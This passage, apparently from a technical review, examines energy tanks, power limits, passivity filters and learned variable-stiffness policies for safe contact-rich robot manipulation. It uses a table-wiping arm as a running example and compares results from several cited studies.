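| Force and impedance control with a power-limited tank | 26 | 34 |
| Hjorth and colleagues' controller, also with a power-limited tank | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The power-limited tank alone cannot explain the soft landings, because the controller with the hardest impacts also had one. Hjorth and colleagues' controller also softened its spring to keep the arm's total energy below 0.7 J, and added damping when the power of its motion exceeded 0.5 W. They credit the softer spring and the tank's limit together, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

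A limit this low would also slow wiping. At 0.175 W, an arm working against 10 N of drag can move at only 1.75 cm/s instead of 10 cm/s. Hjorth and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit by hand is a drawback of their method.

### Does passivity require a power limit?

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* states that passivity requires limiting the tank's power as well as its energy. Hjorth and colleagues similarly warn that a rapid rise in the arm's energy can be unstable even if the tank is bounded.

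The claim about passivity doesn't follow from the definition, which compares amounts of energy regardless of how fast it moves. An ideal tank is therefore passive at any power. For example, if 1 J passes from the tank to the arm in a millisecond, the average power is 1,000 W, but the arm gains 1 J, the tank loses 1 J, and the total is unchanged.

A power limit helps keep a digital controller from using more energy than the tank holds. If the controller checks the tank once every millisecond, a force that delivers 200 W can use 0.2 J between checks, which may be more than a nearly empty tank has left. At 1 W it can use only 1 mJ, which a small reserve covers. The two-layer teleoperation design offers an alternative to a fixed power limit: it compares the most energy the next step could use with the energy left in the tank.

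When the tank is empty, the controller in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* freezes the stiffness but keeps the spring active. The policy can still move the target by up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis with every command, and this can keep adding energy after the tank has run out. The power limit used in deployment restricts this to at most 0.5 W, or 30 J a minute, but does not make the arm passive.

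The power limit mainly protects whoever the arm touches. A 60 J tank with a 1 W limit can put no more than 0.1 J into the arm during the first tenth of a second, which leaves time for a collision detector to react. Over ten seconds of free motion without friction, though, 1 W adds up to 10 J and brings the 3 kg arm to 2.6 m/s, so the arm's total energy still needs its own limit. To enforce the power limit, Hjorth and colleagues reduce only the spring force, whereas the reinforcement learning controller also scales down the damping, which makes the arm brake less just when it is drawing too much power.

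### Making a safe action passive

Raiola, Cardenas and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Safety and Energy Aware Impedance Controller for Collaborative Robots*, limit the energy of the arm and its spring directly. For a single mass, when the total exceeds E_max, their controller lowers the stiffness to

k = (2E_max − mv²)/(x_d − x)²

With an energy limit of 0.7 J, an arm at rest 10 cm from its target gets a stiffness of 140 N/m. At 1,000 N/m, the spring would hold 5 J. A second rule raises the damping when the controller's power exceeds P_max. If the spring pulls with 14 N while the arm moves at 0.1 m/s, it delivers 1.4 W, and a damping of 90 N·s/m reduces the net power to 0.5 W. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a similar method that gradually lowers the stiffness as the energy approaches its limit and adds damping when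 the arm has too much kinetic energy.

These rules make the arm gentler but break passivity. As the arm returns to its target, the first rule stiffens the spring again to hold the total at 0.7 J, which replaces energy that the damping has removed. Raiola and colleagues therefore put an energy tank at each joint. The joint's torque shrinks with the energy left in its tank, but an empty tank does not cut the torque to zero, because the motion of the other links could then drag the joint along.

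Califano and colleagues consider this kind of design circular because the designer starts with a passive controller, adds a safety rule that destroys passivity, then adds a tank to restore it. They question why the arm should also be passive if the safety rule already makes it harmless.

Part of the answer is that Raiola and colleagues' rules limit the energy at any moment and the rate of supply, but not the total supplied over time. If the arm chattered against the table, its controller could go on supplying 0.5 W indefinitely, whereas a 3 J tank would stop it after six seconds. But the same tank would stop useful wiping, which takes 1 W, after three seconds. A supervising program has to refill the tank for wiping to continue, and every refill raises the total energy that the arm can deliver. The objection is therefore serious for tasks that need a steady supply of energy.

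Califano and colleagues' own reply is to use tanks mainly to monitor energy and power, rather than to restore passivity for its own sake. They mention a flying robot that uses a spike in the tank's power to detect that it has lost contact with a surface. Shahriari's *Passivity-Based Force/Motion Planning and Control for Tactile Manipulation* (2024) develops ways to learn how much energy a task needs and how that need changes during the task.

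With such a record, the wiping arm's supervisor could compare the power demand with the expected 1 W or so and withhold a refill when the two differ. If the cloth slipped off the edge of the table and the arm shot forward at 0.5 m/s under a 20 N pull, the demand would jump to 10 W. If a hand stopped the cloth, the demand would fall to almost nothing. The supervisor could then retract the arm, but the tank would not reduce the force on a hand that stays still.

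## Policies that choose their own stiffness

Unlike an energy tank, a softer spring reduces the force on a hand that stays still. When the cloth slides from the table onto a hand 2.5 cm thick, the force rises from 20 N to 45 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, but only to 25 N at 200 N/m.

Softness makes the arm less accurate along the table. Friction holds the cloth back with 10 N, so the cloth trails its target by 1 cm at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 5 cm at 200 N/m, and may miss the stain. The arm should therefore be soft towards the table and stiff along it. In the air, where it still has to aim, it should be stiff in every direction. No fixed stiffness meets all these needs, so many researchers now have the policy choose the stiffness as well as the motion.

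A soft spring stores more energy than a stiff one at the same force. To press with 20 N at 200 N/m, the target has to be 10 cm below the tabletop, and the spring then holds 1 J, compared with 0.2 J at 1000 N/m. If the cloth slips off the edge of the table, that energy speeds up the arm.

### What each kind of command can get wrong

A policy's action space is the set of commands it can give. Four kinds of action space are common in contact work, and a mistake by the policy creates a different hazard in each.

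| Policy commands | To press with 20 N | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | Torques equivalent to 20 N at the cloth | If the cloth loses contact, the arm accelerates at 6.7 m/s² until the next command |
| Position, with fixed stiffness | Target 2 cm below the table at 1,000 N/m | Each centimetre of error in height changes the force by 10 N |
| Position and stiffness | Target 10 cm below the table at 200 N/m | If only the stiffness jumps to 1,000 N/m, the force rises to 100 N |
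| Force | 20 N downwards | If the cloth loses contact, the arm keeps moving down until it hits something |

In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019), Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues consider torque commands safer in contact than position commands because the commanded torque limits the force. But a policy that commands torques has to steady the arm at its own slow update rate, whereas a virtual spring reacts within the fast control loop. In their simulations, torque policies failed to learn even to follow a path through the air. Zhang and colleagues find in their survey of safe learning that most learned contact policies command a pose, a force or an impedance instead.

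Force commands work well when a hand is under the cloth, since the arm still presses with 20 N, but contact from the side is a problem. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompVLA* that robots of this type often hold position stiffly in the directions where they don't control force, so an unexpected contact there can produce a large force.

### Learning stiffness by trial and error

*Learning variable impedance control* (Buchli, Stulp, Theodorou and Schaal, 2011) describes a reinforcement learning method that starts from a rough movement, tries random variations of it and shifts towards those that score best. It adjusts both the path and the stiffness of each joint over time. According to Martín-Martín and colleagues, the work showed that a robot could complete a task with less energy this way. They also note that the method needs an initial solution and that joint stiffnesses learned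 on one robot don't transfer well to one with different joints.

Martín-Martín and colleagues therefore trained policies from scratch and moved the stiffness to the end effector. Their policy commanded a change of pose and a stiffness and damping for each of six axes twenty times a second. A 500 Hz controller turned these commands into torques. They compared this action space with joint torques, velocities, positions and impedances, and with end-effector positions at low, medium and high fixed stiffness. They trained each kind of policy five times in simulation on each of three tasks: following a path in the air, opening a door and wiping a table of unknown height.

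Variable stiffness helped most with wiping. Policies that chose their own stiffness pressed with an average of 28 N and wiped the largest share of the stain, while the others pressed harder on average or too lightly to clean. On the door task, policies with a medium fixed stiffness did just as well and learned faster, because the researchers happened to pick a suitable value.

The wiping reward penalised force only above 40 N, the arm's payload, so pressing at 35 N incurred no more penalty than pressing at 10 N. On a real arm without force sensing, the best policy succeeded in 8 of 10 whiteboard trials. In one failure it left part of the mark, and in the other it moved abruptly and triggered the safety stop.

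Adding stiffness to a policy's commands need not slow learning, even though it gives the policy more to learn. In *ImpedanceMimic* (2026), which trained simulated bodies to imitate movements such as running, learning was no slower with 45 commands than with 15. With fixed stiffness and damping, the bodies matched the recorded poses but not the contact forces.

### Inferring stiffness from demonstrations

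Most current policies learn from demonstrations, which record where the tool went and sometimes how hard it pushed, but not how stiff the person's arm was. A 10 N push could come from a stiffness of 1,000 N/m with the target position 1 cm beyond the contact, or from 200 N/m with the target 5 cm beyond it.

An older approach sets the robot's stiffness from the variance across repeated demonstrations. The robot is stiff where people always follow nearly the same path, on the assumption that accuracy matters there, and soft where their paths differ. Martín-Martín and colleagues object that variance reflects how the demonstrations differ, not the constraints that the surroundings impose.

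This can fail badly in wiping. Suppose people wipe stains in different places, so their paths vary by 5 cm along the table, while the tabletop keeps the height constant to within 1 mm. If stiffness is inversely proportional to variance, the robot becomes 2,500 times as stiff towards the table as along it, when it should be softer towards the table. The method also requires repeated demonstrations of the same motion, but demonstrations for camera-based policies usually differ every time.

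In *Adaptive Compliance Policy*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead use the measured force to make the robot soft along the force and stiff in all other directions. They look for a stiffness that avoids large forces and still tracks the path well, rather than the person's true stiffness. Kim and colleagues later adapted the rule so that the stiffness along the force is 500 N/m below 1 N, 200 N/m above 15 N, and falls linearly in between. A demonstrated push of 8 N therefore gets a stiffness of 350 N/m, and the robot reproduces the push by aiming for a target 2.3 cm beyond the contact.

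Hou and colleagues prove that one soft direction is enough to keep the robot's motion from conflicting with the surfaces it touches, under three assumptions:

- Contact forces are much larger than friction, gravity and inertia.
- Every contact carries some force.
- The contacts do not pinch the tool.

Wiping violates the first assumption. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the measured force tilts 27° away from the vertical, and the soft direction tilts with it. If the stiffness is 200 N/m along the force and 500 N/m across it, the stiffness towards the table is 260 N/m instead of 200 N/m, which is a modest error. A key in a lock could violate the third assumption, because the lock holds the key from opposite sides.

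Before contact, there is also no force for the rule to use, though the robot should already be lowering its stiffness. Hou and colleagues average the force record over one second, so the stiffness in the training data starts to fall before the tool touches anything.

In *Impedance Cloning*, Takahashi, Oishi and colleagues (2026) try to recover the operator's own stiffness from a single demonstration. They assume that the person's stiffness and intended position change slowly, so several readings taken close together are enough to estimate both. Their software keeps 1,000 guesses and favours those that best predict the measured torque. With the recovered values, a robot handled ten kinds of cup successfully in 84 of 100 trials, compared with 82 when stiffness came from the variance of ten demonstrations and 74 when stiffness was fixed.

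In a wiping test, the force changed by 0.13 N for each centimetre the board rose, compared with 0.34 to 0.83 N with fixed stiffness. In both tasks, though, the robot replayed values recovered from a demonstration. The results support this way of representing a movement, but neither task tested whether a policy can choose the right stiffness for a new scene.

### Policies that sense force but command position

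Giving a policy force readings is a smaller change than letting it set the stiffness. *ForceVLA* (2025) combines force and torque readings with images and language in a vision-language-action model, but the model still outputs motion. It uses a mixture of experts, a group of small networks that handle different inputs.

*FR-VLA* (2026) adds a step that uses the images and the instruction to estimate how much the force readings should matter at each stage of a task. In one trial, a cable plug jammed twice, and the policy pulled back and tried again each time until it inserted the plug. Over six task stages with 20 trials each, the policy succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, 20.8 percentage points more than the best competing model. It succeeded in 90% of gear assembly trials, compared with 70% for a version that gave force readings more weight when the force was large. A falling force can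 also matter, because it may mean that a jammed part is coming free.

A policy of this kind can respond to force only with its next command. Until then, the fixed spring determines how hard the arm presses. *FAVLA* (2026) shortens the wait by updating its actions more often when it predicts a change in force. It succeeded in 88.8% of trials on five tasks and lowered peak forces.

### Policies that command compliance

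Hou and colleagues' policy takes in images, recent poses and force readings. It outputs the pose it predicts the robot will reach, a second target that produces the desired force, and the stiffness in the soft direction. They tested it on flipping objects up against a fixture, with 100 trials per policy. It succeeded in 96% of trials, while a uniformly soft policy (500 N/m) succeeded in 23% and a stiff one in 14%. It also cleaned a vase in 15 of 16 trials, while the uniformly soft policy succeeded in 7 because friction pushed its wiper off course. The stiff policy broke its tool on the fourth trial.

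Kim and colleagues applied the idea to a vision-language-action model. One part of their model predicts the motion, and a second, called the compliance expert, predicts the stiffness and how far to shift the target. The model learns from force measurements but doesn't need a force sensor when it runs. They evaluated each model in three runs of 20 episodes per task.

| Model | Erasing a whiteboard | Tipping a box | Pressing a cup dispenser | Average |
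|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, without force or compliance | 17.8% | 31.7% | 45.0% | 31.5% |
| *ForceVLA* | 68.1% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' model | 92.9% | 73.3% | 35.0% | 67.1% |

The compliant model did worst on the dispenser because it often missed the small button, and compliance can't correct a large error in aim. In the erasing task, models without compliance tended to press so hard that they triggered the arm's safety stop.

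Part of the improvement may come from lower stiffness rather than from the model choosing its stiffness well, because Kim and colleagues ran the competing models at the highest stiffness their own model could use. When they fixed their own model's stiffness at that value, its success rate at tipping the box, measured over ten episodes, fell from 70% to 40%. They did not test a fixed low stiffness.

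Zanetti, Sirintuna and colleagues (2026) include that comparison in *Imp-ACT* and also measure force. During their demonstrations, a controller stiffens the arm along its direction of motion when it falls more than 5 cm behind its target, and softens it again as the contact force drops. The operator only steers, and the software records the stiffness along with the motion. The trained policy predicts both 50 times a second from two cameras, the arm's state and a force sensor. The stiffness can range from 200 to 1,000 N/m along the direction of motion and stays at 200 N/m in the other two directions.

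They ran each policy 25 times on each task. The forces below come from successful trials only, and the peak force is the average of the highest force in each trial.

| Task | Stiffness | Success | Average force (N) | Average peak (N) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | Learned | 100% | 24.3 | 43.2 | 20.3 |
| | Fixed, 200 N/m | 96% | 24.0 | 45.0 | 25.6 |
| | Fixed, 1,000 N/m | 100% | 41.4 | 94.4 | 16.9 |
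| Inserting a plug | Learned | 76% | 12.3 | 23.0 | 15.8 |
| | Fixed, 200 N/m | 60% | 13.8 | 31.3 | 18.2 |
| | Fixed, 1,000 N/m | 72% | 20.3 | 38.4 | 15.1 |

In wiping, the policy with learned stiffness pressed with half the peak force of the stiff policy but only slightly less force than the soft one, so a fixed soft spring would have protected a hand on the board from hard pressing nearly as well. The learned policy finished five seconds sooner than the soft one, and its contact force vibrated far less.

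### Disagreement over which direction to soften

Hou and colleagues soften the arm along the contact force, while Zanetti and colleagues stiffen it along the motion. For wiping, both rules make the arm soft towards the surface and stiff along it. For inserting a plug, the rules conflict because the motion and the main force lie along the same line. Zanetti and colleagues' rule also makes the arm stiffest towards the table as the cloth comes down, when it might land on a hand.

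In *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a general vision-language model to set the stiffness about once a second, while a separate policy controls the motion. They give the model yet another rule, which is to keep stiffness low along the motion and high across it. If the model applied this rule literally to wiping a table, the arm would be stiff towards the table. They also tell the model to use the lowest stiffness during contact, which may offset the problem.

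Their system has a useful safeguard that works even if the model outputs an unsafe stiffness. A 1,000 Hz controller multiplies the model's stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, which it lowers when the measured force is too high. If the model outputs 1,000 N/m, the controller can reduce this to 200 N/m, so a target 4.5 cm inside a hand produces 9 N instead of 45 N. At the reduced stiffness, a target 20 cm inside would still produce 40 N.

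Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated tasks and counted a trial as failed if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. The system raised the success rate on most tasks, and the average rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, but most trials still failed. They also had a real arm wipe a whiteboard and push a 3 kg box, and the force stayed within safe limits in the runs they show.

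### When resistance calls for more stiffness

Some tasks require the robot to push harder when something resists it, such as a tight bottle cap or a part stuck in a groove. For these cases, *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a layer beneath it that compares the commanded speed with the actual speed. If the robot moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 s, the layer gradually stiffens the arm, but only in the direction of the commanded motion.

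Over 60 trials, success rose from 52% to 90%. At the highest resistance in the groove, the median peak force across the direction of motion was 18.3 N, compared with 47.5 N for an arm that was stiff in every direction. The highest values in five trials were 21 N and 107 N, respectively.

The same layer would be dangerous on the wiping arm. If the edge of the cloth ran into a hand, the layer would stiffen the arm to overcome the resistance. With Cufino and colleagues' settings for the groove, the 3 kg arm could push with up to 45 N before any stiffening. The layer can add up to 2,000 N/m of stiffness, which adds up to 100 N at their 5 cm limit on the distance to the target. The force would rise by at most about 35 N in the first three seconds, so a person would usually have time to pull away unless the hand was trapped.

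Cufino and colleagues include an energy tank, but it would not prevent this. Stiffening the spring by 2,000 N/m at a stretch of 5 cm takes 2.5 J, which is less than the 2.9 J their tank starts with above its minimum. They state that the method does not support tasks in which the robot may meet unexpected obstacles.

### Rare errors and the worst case

Learned compliance lowers the force in a typical trial, but it doesn't limit what the policy can do in an unusual one. If a policy completes 25 trials without a dangerous push, the true rate of such pushes could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. None of these experiments included a hand on the surface, so even many more of the same trials would not cover that case.

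The most dangerous error is to stiffen the arm at the wrong moment. Suppose the policy presses on the table at 200 N/m, with its target 10 cm below the surface, and the cloth slides onto the hand, which is 2.5 cm thick. The force is then 25 N. If the policy now mistakes contact for free motion and raises the stiffness to 1,000 N/m before it moves the target, the force rises to 125 N. A policy with a fixed stiffness of 1,000 N/m would have pressed on the hand with only 45 N, because it would have needed a target only 2 cm below the surface to press equally hard on the table.

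Such a mistake is plausible because policies often judge the stage of a task from images. When cleaning a curved surface, *FR-VLA* distinguished contact from free motion with a balanced accuracy of 80.6%, its lowest across five tasks. Most of its errors came near the start and end of contact, when a policy that sets stiffness would be changing it.

Luo and colleagues' cap on the distance to the target still limits the force of steady pressing if the designer also caps the stiffness. Caps of 5 cm and 1,000 N/m limit it to 50 N. With the same distance cap, a spring set to 200 N/m can push with no more than 10 N. Neither cap stops a policy from adding energy by repeatedly stiffening and softening the spring. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their controller has no proof of stability, and Zanetti and colleagues propose a passivity filter as future work.

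## Passivity filters around learned policies

A passivity filter works from the energy that a policy's commands would put into the arm and needs no access to the policy itself. An engineer can therefore put the same filter around a policy trained by trial and error, trained on demonstrations or downloaded ready-made.

### The filter loop

At each step of the fast control loop, the filter does the following:

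1. Read the policy's latest command and calculate the joint torques w_k that the controller would apply.
2. Multiply those torques by the current joint speeds to predict the power p, and multiply p by the step length Δt to predict the energy.
3. If p is positive, calculate γ = min(1, P_max/p, (E_k − ε)/(pΔt)), where P_max is the power limit, E_k the energy in the tank and ε its minimum level. Otherwise set γ to 1.
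4. Apply γw_k. When the tank is at its minimum, γ is zero and the filter blocks the command.
5. At the end of the step, read the joint angles, calculate the energy actually used and subtract it from the tank.

The torque that cancels gravity stays outside the loop, because otherwise the arm would fall when the tank ran out.

Suppose the wiping arm's filter runs at 1,000 Hz with a power limit of 2 W:

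| Situation | Force wanted (N) | Speed (m/s) | Power (W) | γ | Force applied (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal wiping | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cloth slips off the table edge | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Normal wiping with 0.5 mJ left | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cloth stuck against a hand | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The last row shows that the filter does nothing to a force that moves nothing.

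Step 2 is only a prediction, but step 5 is exact if the torque stays constant during the step, as in Folkertsma and Stramigioli's calculation, because the torque then comes outside the integral:

∫ w_kᵀq̇ dt = w_kᵀ ∫ q̇ dt = w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k)

Suppose a motor applies 10 N·m for 20 ms while its joint speeds up steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 rad/s. The joint turns 0.01 rad, so the motor delivers 0.1 J. Multiplying the initial power by the time would give only 0.04 J.

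Zanella and colleagues built their 2023 method on this result because reinforcement learning also proceeds in steps, so the tank needs no approximate integration. However, the sum must run in the loop that sets the torque. If a 50 Hz policy drives an impedance controller that updates the torque at 1,000 Hz, the filter must add 20 products for each policy command.

Their tank never refills, so its level stays the same when w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k) is negative and the arm is returning energy to its motors. The passivity proof for an ordinary tank still holds, with a wider margin, because the arm and tank together lose the energy the motors absorb.

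### How much energy to put in the tank

If the tank's energy budget is large enough, the filter never acts, and Zanella and colleagues call such a tank a trick to prove passivity formally. They argue that a designer should start from the task energy, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Schindlbeck and Haddadin. Without refills, the task energy is the total energy that leaves the tank during the task.

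The researchers estimate how much energy the task needs by running the finished policy for 100 episodes without the filter and taking the highest total. They then start the tank slightly above that figure. Without this margin, if episodes are statistically alike, the next one would have a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the tank's starting energy, and a robot that wiped 100 tables a day would stop needlessly about once a day.

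With a budget this tight, an empty tank signals a fault, because the task has used more energy than it ever did in normal operation. The signal can be slow if the fault occurs early in the task. Suppose the wiping arm starts a one-minute job with 66 J, 10% more than it needs. If a fault raises its power from 1 W to 10 W at the start, the tank takes 6.6 seconds to empty. The same fault after 54 seconds empties it in 1.2 seconds. A fault that reduces the energy used, such as a cloth caught against a hand, never empties the tank.

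Zanella and colleagues tested the filter on a policy that another group had trained to open a door. In simulation, a seven-joint arm had to turn the handle of a door whose position changed in each episode. The researchers then added an outside force strong enough to make the arm use more energy than the task normally took. The filter stopped the arm's energy use at the budget, whereas it kept growing without the filter. The policy needed no retraining. The test did not measure how hard the arm pushed or whether it still opened the door.

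A single energy budget also suits wiping poorly, because every wiping job is different. In *Tactile-Morph Skills*, Zhang, Karacan and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the energy from the planned path, speed and pressing force, using data from a real robot moving over a curved surface. On new paths over that surface, the predicted total was off by about 2% on average. An expert's estimate, which multiplied friction by the planned force and speed, was off by 116%. The network's error rose to about 12% on a flat surface and 10% on a slope.

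For a 60 J wipe, a 2% error is 1.2 J and a 12% error is about 7 J, so the tank needs a larger margin on unfamiliar surfaces. The network also predicts how the power should vary along the path, which could reveal a fault long before the tank is empty. But the network needs the whole path in advance, and a policy that decides its next movement from the latest camera image can't supply it.

### Training inside the tank

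Zanella and colleagues also trained a set of policies with the tank in place. The task, again in simulation, was to swing a motor-driven pendulum up from hanging and hold it upright. They trained another set without the tank, using five random seeds for each.

Policies trained with and without an energy tank ended with about the same reward. Those with a tank learned more slowly, but moved more smoothly and used less energy once trained. During training, the policies without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy.

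That ratio mainly shows how wasteful unrestricted exploration is, because the tank capped how much energy the other policies could use in each episode. It still matters for training on a real arm, where wasted energy goes into collisions and gear wear. However, Zanella and colleagues set the tank's energy budget from a policy that had already learned the task without a tank. On a real arm, that estimate would have to come from a simulation or demonstrations.

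Putting a tank inside the training loop also breaks the Markov property, the assumption behind most reinforcement learning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the policy observes the arm's position and speed and commands a push. The arm moves if the tank holds 1 J but not if it is empty, and the policy's observations are the same in both cases. The tank's level depends on everything the arm has done since the episode began. Without the Markov property, most algorithms lose their proof of convergence to the best policy.

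One fix is to add the tank's level to the policy's observations. This restores the assumption, but the designer may have to retune the training. The other fix is to end the episode when the tank runs out, so that training never includes steps where the arm doesn't follow the policy's commands. Zanella and colleagues did this for the pendulum.

If training episodes end when the energy tank is empty, the reward must never be negative. Otherwise, a policy that is penalized at every step until it succeeds can learn to drain the tank to avoid further penalties.

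### Finding the way through a maze by touch

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* separately tests energy limits applied during training and a filter applied during deployment. A robot arm has to find its way out of a maze by touching the walls, without a camera. The policy receives the arm's position and the measured forces and torques, and it commands a horizontal movement and two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 N/m. An episode ends in failure if the contact force exceeds 40 N.

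This gives four combinations: no treatment of energy, only a filter added after training, only energy limits during training, and both. During training, an episode ends when the policy breaks the limits, but the limits don't alter the policy's commands. A separate network, called a safety critic, learns to predict violations so that a recovery policy can take over.

*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* reports simulated tests of four training set-ups, with 100 episodes for each of three training runs. The filter was off, and each policy had to respect the limits from its own training:

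| Energy limits in training | Success | Violations in 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None (only force counted) |
| 4 J budget | 91.3% | 26 of the energy budget |
| 8 J budget | 99.3% | 2 of the force limit |
| 8 J budget and 0.7 W power limit | 62% | 7 of the energy budget |

These percentages don't show how the policies rank, because each row is from a different test. The policy in the first row would often have failed under the limits in the last row.

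The 62% result corresponds to 114 failed episodes, only seven of which involved a violation. In the other 107, the policy stayed within its limits but didn't reach the exit. The three training runs also differed so widely that at least one must have succeeded in no more than about a fifth of its episodes. The researchers say the power limit stopped policies from changing stiffness aggressively, which made them too cautious to explore the maze.

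The reward may have made learning harder. It subtracts points at every step according to the distance from the exit, and a violation ends the episode. Zanella and colleagues warn against this combination, although the safety critic and a bonus for reaching the exit counteract its effect.

For deployment, the researchers gave every policy the same filter, with a 6 J energy budget and a 0.5 W power limit. The policy trained without energy limits consistently broke the power limit when unfiltered, and each violation counted as a failure. It succeeded in every episode once the filter was added. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, since the filter makes such violations impossible. The more useful result is that the policy still solved the maze when its power was limited, even though it had never trained with a filter.

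With the filter on, training with limits still saved energy. The policy trained on a 4 J budget drained the tank most slowly, and the one trained without limits drained it fastest. The 8 J policy used less energy than the policy without limits and was slightly faster on average. But it exceeded the 40 N force limit twice with the filter running, because neither an energy budget nor a power limit caps force.

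Four policies were each tested three times on a real arm. The three trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine trials, while the one trained without them failed once by pressing too hard at a turn. This is weak evidence that the limits improved reliability, because a single failure among four equally reliable policies would fall on the policy trained without limits a quarter of the time. It is also unclear whether the filter was on during the failed trial, because the paper calls the behaviour non-passive but elsewhere says that the filter kept this policy passive.

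Scaling the damping along with the spring force, as this filter does, has a drawback that the maze would not readily show. Suppose the wiping arm moves through free air at 0.25 m/s, where its spring pulls with 10 N and its damping of 40 N·s/m resists with 10 N. The spring delivers 2.5 W, so a 0.5 W limit gives a scaling factor of 0.2. If the filter scales only the spring force, as Hjorth and colleagues do, the pull falls to 2 N and the damping slows the arm. If it scales both, they still balance at 2 N each, so the arm would hit an obstacle with less force pushing it but still at 0.25 m/s.

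### Charging for energy in both directions

*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* uses an energy tank in both training and deployment. It compares a policy that adjusts a smooth path for the whole movement with one that chooses a new velocity at every step. Both policies learned to follow walls in straight corridors, then had to slide a tool through an unfamiliar maze with bends and slopes.

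On a real arm, the path policy succeeded in 89% of trials and the step-by-step policy in 60%. For 95% of the time, the contact force stayed below 8.5 N with the path policy and below 11.2 N with the step-by-step policy. Both policies used the same tank, so these differences show the effect of the policy type, not of the tank. The researchers observed that the tank often intervened with the more erratic step-by-step policy, which made its movements hesitant.

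The researchers tested the tank's effect in a simulated task where the arm pushed a box, training both kinds of policy with and without a tank. The path policy with a tank learned steadily and had the lowest peak power, while the step-by-step policy without one was the least stable.

Even with the tank, measured power exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time for the path policy in the real maze and 3.1% for the other policy. This is probably because the filter scales the command, while the measured force also depends on the arm's momentum. When a moving arm hits a wall, the force can jump before the next command.

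This tank drains at a rate equal to the absolute value of the power and never refills, so it loses energy whether the arm releases energy or absorbs it. If a person pushes the wiping arm 5 cm against its 1,000 N/m spring and then lets it return, the push stores 1.25 J in the spring and the return releases it. A tank that refills returns to its starting level, apart from losses. Zanella and colleagues' tank loses 1.25 J, and a tank that drains with absolute power loses 2.5 J.

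Double charging makes the proof of passivity more conservative, but it lets anyone who pushes the arm drain the tank. Three such pushes would empty a 6 J tank. It also weakens braking, because the power limit applies to energy that the motors absorb. Suppose the 3 kg arm moves at 0.5 m/s and the controller brakes with 20 N, which absorbs 10 W. Without the power limit, the arm stops in 1.9 cm. A 1 W limit cuts the initial braking force to 2 N, and the arm travels about 12.5 cm before it stops. A filter that limits only the power going into the arm, as in step 3 of the loop above, does not weaken braking.

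### Filtering during training or only afterwards

The maze study with the 40 N limit argues against filtering during training. If the filter corrects a bad command before it reaches the arm, the policy is rewarded for a result that its own command would not have produced, so the reward does not train it to use less energy.

This objection applies mainly when the policy gets no signal that the filter has changed its commands. In the pendulum experiment, an empty tank ended the episode, so the policy lost reward when it used too much energy, and it learned to use less. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* scales commands during training but also penalises the policy for exceeding the power limit. A designer can also let the policy observe γ, so that it can distinguish a weak command from a strong one that the filter has reduced.

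The choice depends largely on where training happens. In simulation, a violation harms nobody, so ending the episode works without a filter. On a real arm, the command that breaks the limit has already moved the arm by the time the episode ends, so the filter should be on from the start and the policy should observe the tank's level.

The filter should stay on in deployment, whether or not it was used in training. Every policy in the maze study, including those trained with energy limits, could exceed those limits when the filter was off. No experiment has trained the same policy with and without the filter on the same contact task and compared the results, so the drawbacks of filtering during training remain uncertain.

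### Alternatives to a tank at run time

The fixed budget is a weakness of all these filters, and *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* lists it as a limitation of its method. *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (Dinc, Daş and colleagues, 2026) uses no tank, which avoids both this weakness and the jitter that a tank's cut-off can cause.

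Their controller makes the arm behave as if it had a chosen mass m, and it varies that mass along with the stiffness K. For motion along one line, the controller is passive if

½ṁv² + ½K̇x² ≤ Dv²

where x is the distance from the target, v the velocity relative to the target and D the damping. The left side is the power that the changes in mass and stiffness add, and the right side is the power that damping removes. At every step, an optimiser picks the rates of change closest to those requested that still satisfy the condition. It can pay for a stiffer spring by making the arm behave as if it were lighter.

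If the arm is still, v is zero and the condition becomes K̇x² ≤ 0, so the controller can't stiffen a stretched spring. This would prevent a policy from stiffening the arm while it presses on a trapped hand, a mistake that an energy tank allows. The protection is incomplete because moving the target makes v nonzero, and in several dimensions the controller can stiffen one direction while softening another.

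Dinc and colleagues tested the controller on a real seven-joint arm while people pushed it. The controller followed the requested stiffness more closely than an energy tank did. The method needs an accurate model of the arm and a measurement of the outside force. The tests used planned stiffness changes, not a learned policy.

*Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* sets the controller's gains in advance, using an energy budget that 90% of short segments of the demonstrations stay within. If the policy's predicted energy is twice the budget, the method halves the stiffness, so the wiping arm would press with 10 N instead of 20 N for the same target.

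In simulation, this raised the average success rate of policies trained on 20 demonstrations from 78.5% to 87.9%. This suggests the usual gains were too stiff for the task as well as for safety. But the stiffness stays fixed while the robot is working, and nothing stops an unusual command from exceeding the budget.

### Imitation and vision-language-action policies

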